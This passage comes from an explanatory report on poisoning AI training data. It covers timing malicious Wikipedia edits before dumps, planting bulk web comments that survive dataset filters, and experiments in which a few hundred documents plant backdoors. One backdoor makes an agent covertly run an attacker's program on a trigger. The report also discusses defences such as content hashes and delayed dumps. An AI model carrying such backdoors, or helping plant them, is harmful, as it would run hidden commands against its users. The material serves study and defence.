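A malicious edit has to be made before the dump, but late enough that editors don't have time to undo it. From 18 months of edits, the researchers estimated that about 32% of reversals take more than an hour. They combined this with the uncertainty in their predictions, using the least favourable end of each range, to find the best time to edit. If an attacker had made one edit timed this way to every English article, about 6.5% of articles would have carried the malicious text into the dump.

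No real attacker would get that far, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive accounts. The 6.5% is more useful as a rough chance that a single edit succeeds, and an attacker targeting one article could try again if an editor reversed the first attempt. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The attack was easier in 22 of these languages than in English, mainly because a smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy and the timing of the copy is more predictable. Datasets for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

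These are estimates from public records. The researchers made no edits, because they thought a live test would harm Wikipedia's volunteers. They reported the problem to Wikimedia, which acknowledged it. They also suggested copying articles in random order or holding back each dump until editors had reviewed recent changes.

Wikimedia has since changed the procedure, apparently for other reasons. It decided on 12 January 2026 to drop the mid-month dump and publish files from a new system alongside the old ones, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task log. The remaining dump runs on the 1st, according to a staff reply about the database files in another entry, *SQL metadata files problem*. An attacker therefore has fewer chances but still knows the day. Neither entry mentions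 a random order or a delay for review.

The new system takes its text from a table of every page's current version, which Wikimedia updates daily, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*. An attacker would presumably have to time an edit to that update, so the 6.5% estimate doesn't apply to the new system. But the old system still produces the file of articles that many people download, and Wikimedia's engineers say they have no plan to remove it. NVIDIA's *Wikipedia*, a guide to the company's tool for preparing training data, still describes downloading the older dumps and gives the 1st and 20th as their dates. Training on a fixed copy remains normal practice. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, published a snapshot from May 2026 and says such snapshots are usually fine for pre-training.

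### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia is now a small part of the largest training sets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training data for Olmo 3. They asked whether an attacker could instead add text to the ordinary web pages that make up the rest, by using software to post comments in bulk. The attacker in their study knows nothing about which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the training process.

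The HalfLife method estimates the chance that a comment reaches the final dataset by multiplying three probabilities: that the page accepts comments, that the comment is still there after software converts the page to plain text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters.

For the first, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl collection and found comment systems on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of pages that already had comments and replaced those comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The extraction software used for Dolma 3 kept 71.9% of them. They then ran the text through Dolma 3's filters. A million crawled pages would shrink like this:

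| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,340 |

The three filters together pass 5.5% of pages, so the full calculation is

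0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00134

or about 0.13% of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference.

Graf and colleagues take 250 documents as the attacker's target, because earlier experiments planted a backdoor with that many. At a success rate of 0.00134 per attempt, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts, or about 167,000 at the rate in the introduction. Automated commenting software could make that many, though the campaign would be large and conspicuous.

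But those 186,000 attempts include the 97% of pages that have no comment system, which an attacker would skip. Only the last two probabilities apply to a comment that someone has posted. By HalfLife's figures, the attack therefore needs 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, published comments, provided that a crawler collects each page while its comment is there.

Most pages are filtered out for reasons that have little to do with the comment. A page in Portuguese, for example, fails the English filter whatever the comment says. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with altered ones, so the planted text made survival only somewhat less likely. Having GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, brought no significant improvement. Choosing better pages would probably help an attacker more than improving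 the wording. Anyone can run Dolma 3's published filters on a page before commenting on it, but the study didn't measure how much that would help.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that attackers can't get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements on other people's pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that load advertisements. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement.

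Other crawlers do run those scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages again in a real browser. Three-quarters of the slots then held an advertisement in a separate frame, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, but none of it came from an advertiser. It was all either stray code or topic suggestions that Google had generated to fill an empty slot.

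Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, the researchers planted four kinds of text in pages that had already passed the quality filters, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What they looked for afterwards | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
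| Trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Trigger followed by gibberish | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | The exact repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore removed most of what a backdoor depends on, but left about two-thirds of the biased claims. The harmful answers also survived 70% of the time after the trigger was gone. Paraphrasing gives little protection against harmful claims because it preserves their meaning.

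This complicates the target of 250 documents, which comes from experiments with backdoors. If a developer rewrites its data, an attacker who needs the trigger to survive would need far more comments than one who only wants to spread a claim:

| Assumptions | Attempts needed for 250 surviving documents |
|---|---|
| Pages taken at random from the crawl | 186,000 |
| Pages taken at random, but comments possible only where no account is needed | 820,000 |
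| Only pages with a comment system | 6,300 |
| Only pages with a comment system, and a claim must survive rewriting | 9,700 |
| Only pages with a comment system, and a trigger must survive rewriting | 94,000 |

The 820,000 figure reflects a finding in the paper's appendix that only 84,429 (23%) of 372,883 pages with comment systems accepted posts from people without an account. The main calculation counts all 372,883 as open to attack.

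### How far to trust the 0.13%

The researchers posted some of the study's comments to a copy of WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own machines, and confirmed that the text came through extraction. None of the comments were ever on the live web. The test shows that the mechanism works on a site that allows anonymous comments, but not how many real sites would publish a stranger's comment or how long it would stay up.

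Replacing existing comments also assumes that each new one gets past the site's spam filter and moderator. If nine in ten were blocked or removed before the next crawl, the attacker would have to post about 63,000 comments instead of 6,300. Nobody has measured the actual proportion, and measuring it properly would require posting spam on thousands of websites.

Duplicate removal is another weak point. It made no difference in the HalfLife test, but the Olmo 3 team discarded three-quarters of its remaining documents at that step, probably because it combined 104 crawls, in which the same page turns up repeatedly, while Graf and colleagues sampled only one. Removing duplicates may not protect a developer, because the newest copy of each page stays in the dataset and includes the comment unless a moderator has deleted it.

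The estimate is probably the right order of magnitude for Dolma 3 if sites publish the comments. Before deduplication, the Olmo 3 filters kept 15% of all documents, close to the 12% of comment pages that passed the equivalent steps in HalfLife. The estimate would be nearly zero for a developer that strips out comments before extracting text, as Graf and colleagues recommend.

They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 to show that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. The comparison is loose because one figure is a share of crawled pages and the other is a share of a finished dataset. An attacker would also have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it to reach 0.13%.

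### Poison already in the archives

By late 2026 there was direct evidence that crawlers collect deliberately bad text. Some website owners who object to AI companies taking their work now serve junk to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of several tools that do this. Nepenthes, a tarpit, traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages to waste its time. Poison Fountain supplies text and code that read normally but contain errors.

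The researchers found eight public sites that members of Reddit communities had described as serving such material. They downloaded and checked every copy that Common Crawl made of these sites between January and June 2026. The copies contained 564 distinct documents of this kind from three sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's homemade tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The researchers found none from the other five, for reasons that included a block on AI crawlers and a page that loaded its text by script. One Nepenthes page from early 2025 had also reached FineWeb, a finished public dataset that developers use to train language models.

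These 564 documents aren't comparable to the 250 that planted a backdoor, even though there are more than twice as many. The 564 came from three unrelated generators, and most were incoherent text meant to waste a crawler's time, with no common trigger for a model to learn. They show that an outsider can get text into a web-scale training set, but provide little evidence of the damage such text could do.

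The filters were poor at spotting errors. Three annotators examined 164 samples of Poison Fountain's code and found faults in 66.5%, such as broken logic or misused functions. Yet 93.6% of its code passed the published filters for the training data of StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. That training data comes from code repositories, not web pages, so this tests what would happen if somebody uploaded the code to a repository. A trivial change in punctuation raised the survival rate of tarpit text from 16.4% to 91.9%. These documents got through because they were laid out like good writing or working code, which is what the filters check.

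In HalfLife, only 5.5% of altered pages passed. The results differ mostly because of what surrounds the poison. A comment passes or fails with the random page it sits on, which may be short, repetitive or in another language, whereas the people behind Poison Fountain control the whole document.

Propaganda has entered Common Crawl in larger amounts. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's disinformation research unit, found about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network there by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The network's main English site has a directory of its pages, which helps crawlers find them. By contrast, many sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network, load their articles by script, so Common Crawl holds their pages without the article text.

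DFRLab then tested whether a model had learned such material. It gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, the first sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original words. The model reproduced an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost exactly. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site in another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

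The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to what a model learns. Meta may have filtered out the Doppelgänger site, or the model may have learned its claims without memorising the wording, which this test would miss. The RT result doesn't prove that Common Crawl was the source either, since other sites could have copied the article. DFRLab couldn't test Pravda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Its evidence shows that an archive collected Pravda's pages but not that any model trained on them, although DFRLab says that training data has already been compromised.

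### Filters that outsiders can't test

All these measurements rely on public archives and published filters, because AI companies don't disclose what their crawlers fetch or keep. Their collections could differ from Common Crawl. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of the web infrastructure company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. A company that respects those blocks would miss pages that a general archive might hold. But a company whose crawler runs scripts would collect Glassbridge articles that Common Crawl missed.

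The filters differ too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes preparing web pages, code and scientific documents separately for a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (the units of text a model reads). A comment that passes Dolma 3's filters might fail Reflection AI's, and one that fails Dolma 3's might pass. Large companies can afford stricter checks, and DFRLab expects smaller developers to be more exposed because they rely more on public data. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested whether private filters catch fluent false text better than the public ones do.

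Secrecy about training data and filters makes an attack harder to plan, because the attacker can't test text against the filters. It also stops outsiders from checking the data afterwards. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues could find the Nepenthes page in FineWeb because anyone can download and search that dataset. Only a company's own staff can run the same search on its private training data.

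## How much poisoned training text does it take to change a model?

The target of 250 documents, which led to the estimate of 6,300 comments, comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that for a simple backdoor, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

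### The same 250 documents in models of four sizes

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained each of the eight combinations of model size and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

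Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers tested for the backdoor by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard each token is to predict, so gibberish scores high. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

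No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. The last column below gives approximate values from the charts in Anthropic's account of the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share poisoned by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
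| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. For the largest model, the share was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attacker had needed 0.1%, the same model would have required about 155,000 documents of that length.

The smallest model had by far the highest share of poisoned training text and showed the weakest effect. With 500 poisoned documents, all four model sizes ended with a similar rise, between about 355 and 460. The researchers tested only three quantities, so the minimum for this backdoor could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents.

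They also didn't vary the documents' length. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens of poison, compared with 420,000 in 250 of the longer documents. The estimate of 6,300 comments assumes that short comments work as well as documents more than 30 times as long, which neither study tested.

### How the number varies

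Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The attack required more of them when they were concentrated in a few batches (the groups of texts a model processes between updates to its weights), possibly because fewer updates then included poisoned text.

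The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. When they trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000. In the formulas they fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so they call it near-constant.

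The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, made a much bigger difference. With 1,000 examples in total, GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's settings can't predict exactly how many poisoned examples the attack will need.

More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs intended to make an agent with 4 billion parameters secretly call a tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, one run could learn the backdoor while another with the same data but different random starting conditions did not. The amount of clean data varied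 only fourfold, though, so this is a weaker test of whether the poisoned share matters than Souly's experiments, which covered a hundredfold range.

*SilentCall* also found that clean examples kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the hidden behaviour became easier to detect. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an even stronger effect from clean data. It tried to train models to reply in German to users with a particular first name. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, never learned this from 15,000 poisoned examples alone, but adding clean examples could strengthen the behaviour. When there were few poisoned examples, too much clean data weakened it again. The number of poisoned examples is still a better guide than their share to whether poisoning will work, but the amount of clean data also matters.

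### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor in Pythia. Some of the effect remained after at least 1,700 more training steps, and how much depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. In the Llama experiments, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero when about 100,000 clean examples followed the poisoned ones.

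Targeted training worked faster. The researchers trained the poisoned models on questions in German with answers in English, as a stand-in for developers' safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training does something similar for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, because it teaches refusals, but a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor would be less likely to have suitable examples if its behaviour is unusual.

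In a harder test a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text that included the poison. They then gave the models clean training in three stages: example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The finished agents turned users' requests into computer commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server, where the attacker could change the program at any time.

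The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's help. Poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents. The table gives success after all three stages of clean training, averaged over three runs.

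| Parameters | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's main figure, about 92%, is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts produces the harmful command. This measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but a single request to the largest model produced the command about half the time.

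With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 30% before the clean training stages to 92% after the first one, because the model had now learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests. The later stages changed the rate little. A developer who tested the model only before the first clean stage would have underestimated the risk. Ordinary tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor before or after it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and without the trigger the finished agents almost never gave the harmful command.

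The form of the poisoned text also mattered. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose that stated the rule, such as a technical note describing what happens at a certain file path, while imitation conversations that demonstrated the behaviour produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the stated rule as a fact about the world, which later training in how to answer did not correct.

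### Where 250 documents were not enough

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five combinations of model size and trigger, and had no successes after the clean training. But their documents were only roughly 200 tokens each, so the 250 contained about an eighth as much poisoned text as in Souly's study. A run with 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison, and it gave the 4-billion-parameter model a success rate of 1.4% in 32 attempts with the rare string. Getting a model to run a harmful command therefore seems to take far more poisoned text than getting it to write gibberish, even allowing for document length.

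These runs can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters more for such behaviour. With the rare string, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the largest model, which was trained on 100 billion. Dilution might explain the drop, but so might chance, because the researchers ran each of these combinations only once. When they ran the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with ten times as much poison, the success rates ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, all below the 20.8% it reached with less.

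The larger dose would also be much harder to deliver. At the survival rates Graf and colleagues measured for comments, an attacker would have to publish over 12 million comments to get 500,000 documents into a training set.

### Shifting a preference between two companies

Graf and colleagues tested a different kind of harm, in which the attacker wants a model to favour one company over another whenever someone compares them, with no trigger needed. For each of three pairs of companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short questions and answers favouring the first company. They used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter.

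The researchers tested each model by comparing the probability it assigned to an answer favouring the first company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. In clean models, the answer favouring the first company was more probable 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate before and after instruction tuning, the clean fine-tuning that trains a model to answer requests.

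| Parameters | Poisoned share | Approximate poisoned tokens | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
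| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the shift in a model's preferences followed the amount of poisoned text more closely than its share of the training data. The smallest model, with 0.01% poisoned text, and the 709-million-parameter model, with 0.001%, were trained on similar amounts of it, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. Beyond a few million poisoned tokens, adding more made little difference.

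Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the two largest kept 4% and 14%. At the lowest dose, the largest model kept about 20%. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, a remaining shift of two or three points could easily be noise. When the researchers wrote the poison as plain text, without labels marking the question and answer, the largest model kept no measurable shift.

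Larger models therefore kept less of a company preference in one study but more of a backdoor that runs commands in the other. The studies tested different behaviours and used different later training, so neither result refutes the other. The poisoned texts were also repeated unusually often. At the lowest dose, the 1.3-billion-parameter model must have been trained on each of the 40 poisoned texts about 260 times.

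### Why a trigger and a belief may follow different rules

A rare trigger appears only in the poisoned texts. If a training set contains 250 texts with the trigger, all 250 teach the planted behaviour, even if a billion clean pages are added. Those pages may weaken what the model has learned, but none of them contains an example of a different response to the trigger.

When an attacker adds false claims to a training set, it usually also contains true texts on the same subject. Suppose it has 1,000 honest texts about a medicine's safe dose, and an attacker adds 250 that give a dangerous one, so that a fifth of the texts on the subject are false. If the developer collects ten times as much text from the web, there may be 10,000 honest texts, and the attacker's share falls to 2.4%. To keep it at a fifth, the attacker would have to write 2,500 false texts.

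On this reasoning, the effect of poisoned text depends on its share of the text on the same subject, not its share of the whole dataset. That may be why the company preferences followed the amount of poisoned text before instruction tuning. Few web pages argue about whether Citroën or Renault is better on rural roads, so a larger dataset added little to compete with the planted answers. Instruction tuning may then have taught the models to answer comparisons in a more balanced way, whereas no clean example would have shown them what to do after a secret trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by planting the same claim in datasets with different numbers of honest texts about it.

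General damage to a model follows yet another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text as the share of corrupted training text rose. The results approximately fitted

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the data. If a were 1.5, for instance, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage about 32-fold. A simple theory predicts that a should be 2. A small amount of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the clean model was already at its best point, where the error curve is flat, the damage grows with the square of that distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute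 this to rare but informative examples, which have a disproportionate influence on what a model learns. They used larger shares of poison than studies of backdoors do, so the formula may not hold at tiny doses, but it gives a developer some reason to expect dilution to help against general damage.

### Medical misinformation

Wrong medical answers are a more serious example of a shifted belief. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who simulated an attack on a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the hospital group where the team works, says the dataset was the Pile and that an AI model wrote the false medical text.

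The researchers lowered the dose to 0.001% of the training data and still found harm. The review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The 7% is a total, so it probably includes some mistakes a clean model would also make.

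The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100 to generate. At about 500 tokens per article, that is 0.001% of the training tokens, so the estimate assumes that the required share stays the same as models grow. If only the number of articles mattered, far fewer might be enough. For well-documented medical facts, a constant share seems the safer guess, because a larger dataset would also contain more accurate text. The $100 covers only generating the articles, not getting them published, crawled and past the filters.

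The researchers also tested screening the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were harmful. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, a screen with those rates would catch about 64 of them and wrongly flag about 15 harmless ones. False alarms would be a larger share of the flags if harmful answers were rarer than in the test. This kind of screen works without anyone finding the poison in the training data, but it can check only claims that the database covers.

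### Untested at the size of leading models

The largest model in these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Reflection AI's 2026 model was trained on 23.8 trillion, about 90 times as many. If the number of poisoned documents needed stayed near Souly's 250 at that scale, they would make up less than 0.000002% of the training text. No published experiment has tested so small a proportion on a model of that size.

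Either outcome is plausible. Souly and colleagues cite evidence that larger models learn from fewer examples, and attack success rose with model size in every combination that Hu and colleagues tested at the 0.1% dose. Hu's team expects leading models to be at least as vulnerable, but says confirming this would take far more computing than it had. But many developers now train models on carefully chosen text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and nobody knows how well poison survives that stage. Leading models also go through much more reinforcement learning than the 200 practice tasks in Hu's experiment.

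The behaviours tested so far are also simple. Gibberish, a change of language and a fixed command are easy for a model to learn and for a researcher to count. Hu and colleagues are more concerned about a coding agent that inserts a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. The model couldn't learn this behaviour by memorising a string, so planting it might take much more poison, and a test that searches for a fixed output would miss it.

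## What do content hashes and signed snapshots protect against, and at what cost?

A content hash check rejects any file that differs from the approved version, however slightly. This strictness is useful because nobody knows how little poisoned data would change a leading model, so developers can't set a safe limit. The check works best against split-view poisoning, in which someone takes over a web address listed in a dataset and puts different content there. It has no effect on content that was already bad when somebody approved it, and on web data it also rejects many files with harmless changes.

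### The check step by step

Carlini and colleagues proposed the defence in the same paper as the attack. When the maintainer of an image dataset lists a photograph, x, captioned "red bus in Leeds", they also publish its SHA-256 hash, H(x), in the index beside the address and caption. A year later, a user's software downloads the file now at that address, x′, and computes H(x′). The software keeps the file if the two hashes match and discards it otherwise.

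An attacker who buys a domain that hosts some of a dataset's images can replace them, but can't change the hashes of the originals, which are stored in the maintainer's index. The download software would discard a poisoned image because its hash wouldn't match. The attacker can still keep the original images out of new copies of the dataset. In the $60 attack on LAION-400M, that would remove 0.01% of the images, which is unlikely to matter.

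The check therefore stops the attack if the original image was clean, the index reaches the user unaltered and the software compares the hashes. Carlini and colleagues assume all three, and also that maintainers and the makers of download tools are honest.

A hash can also reveal only changes made to a picture after the hash was computed. If a maintainer adds hashes two years after collecting the addresses, a picture that an attacker swapped in the meantime will pass every later check. Carlini's team published backup hashes for the datasets for which it had original or nearly original copies. For LAION-400M, it had only numerical summaries of the original images because nobody had saved the files.

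### Most mismatches are harmless

To measure this drawback, the researchers compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of captioned web images, with what the same URLs returned in 2023.

| Images in Conceptual Captions 3M | Number | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded in 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Online, hash matches | 1.1 million | 33% |
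| Online, hash differs | 1.8 million | 55% |

A user who applied the hash check in 2023 would have discarded 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still available, or about 62%. Websites routinely re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions, any of which changes the hash. A search for hijacked domains in this dataset had found no attack, so nearly all the mismatches were false alarms. The check would have discarded more than half of the images to block an attack that could have reached about 1% of the dataset, the share that expired domains had held.

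Those losses built up over five years, and it is less clear how much a newer dataset would lose. Nine months after LAION-400M was released, 183 million of its 408 million images failed a strict test of similarity to the originals. But 175 million of them had already failed four months earlier. So many early failures and so few later ones suggest that part of the difference came from how the copies were made, not from changes on the websites.

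A developer with billions of images may be able to tolerate the loss. It would do more damage to a small dataset on a specialised subject, and the remaining images may not be typical, since neglected websites are probably the least likely to re-encode their pictures.

The maintainer could lose fewer images by discarding a changed image only if its domain has also changed owner since the index was built. Carlini and colleagues used this combination to look for past attacks but did not test it as a defence. It would have kept almost all of the 1.8 million images, but it would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

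Perceptual hashes are another way to keep more images. A perceptual hash summarises how a picture looks, so a resized or re-encoded copy gets the same hash as the original or a very similar one. COYO-700M came with such hashes. They would prevent many false alarms, but Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because this tolerance lets an attacker adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's. Nobody has yet found a hash that ignores ordinary edits and still resists deliberate forgery, so developers must either discard some harmlessly edited images or give up the protection.

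### A signed snapshot keeps the poison it caught

A publisher can avoid the problem of changed addresses by distributing the files instead of links to them. Carlini and colleagues call this the simplest defence against split-view poisoning, though it is impractical for many image datasets. Everyone who downloads a signed snapshot gets the same bytes, and harmless changes to a website don't cause mismatches.

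Wikipedia's dumps are fixed copies, but an attacker can still poison them by frontrunning, which means editing a page shortly before it is copied. If a dump includes a malicious edit, any hash or signature for the dump covers the false text too. A user who corrected the error would then have a copy that failed the check.

Defending against this attack means changing when the copying happens. One option is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the program will reach a particular one. Editors of the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to reverse vandalism. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a single malicious edit is

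1 − (2.5 ÷ 24) ≈ 0.896

which the paper gives as 89.5%. The estimate assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back. If an attacker restored it each time and it lasted 2.5 hours on every occasion, four rounds would cover 10 of the 24 hours and raise the chance of success from about 10% to 42%. Random order would also help smaller encyclopedias less, because copying them takes less time. With the same speed of reversal, a five-hour dump would protect only half of the articles unless the publisher deliberately slowed it down.

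Random order doesn't make matters worse, although the 10% left exposed is more than the 6.5% that the same researchers estimated for the attack with no defence. The two figures can't be compared because the 6.5% takes the least favourable value for the attacker at each step, while the 10% rests on an average. The paper doesn't give before-and-after estimates using a single method.

The other option is to copy each article, hold the copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding copies for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism reversed before publication from 50% to 90%. The corrections must come only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the extra day to delete good text.

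The 90% figure is based only on edits that someone reversed, so it leaves out vandalism that nobody noticed. A plausible wrong date in a little-read article could go uncorrected for longer than any reasonable delay. The researchers acknowledge that attackers could choose quiet articles, languages with few moderators or changes that look valid to a human reader. For training data, a day's delay does almost no harm, so it is a better option than discarding 62% of a dataset.

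### Labels need protection too

A hash of a photograph does not protect its caption. One version of the LAION-5B dataset included hashes of the image addresses and captions but not of the images themselves, which left the images unprotected.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) shows how much damage changed labels can do. Dahme trained a small network to recognise six kinds of vehicle from about 9,600 sound clips. Relabelling 48 truck clips as cars, 0.5% of the data, made the network mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks made up less than 3% of the clips, so even misclassifying all of them would hardly lower the average. The 48 clips were about a quarter of the trucks in the training data, which makes the attack less subtle than it looks as a share of all the data.

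Dahme's proposed defence ties each label to its recording. A program hashes the clip's identifier, its label and the hashes of its audio and processed files together:

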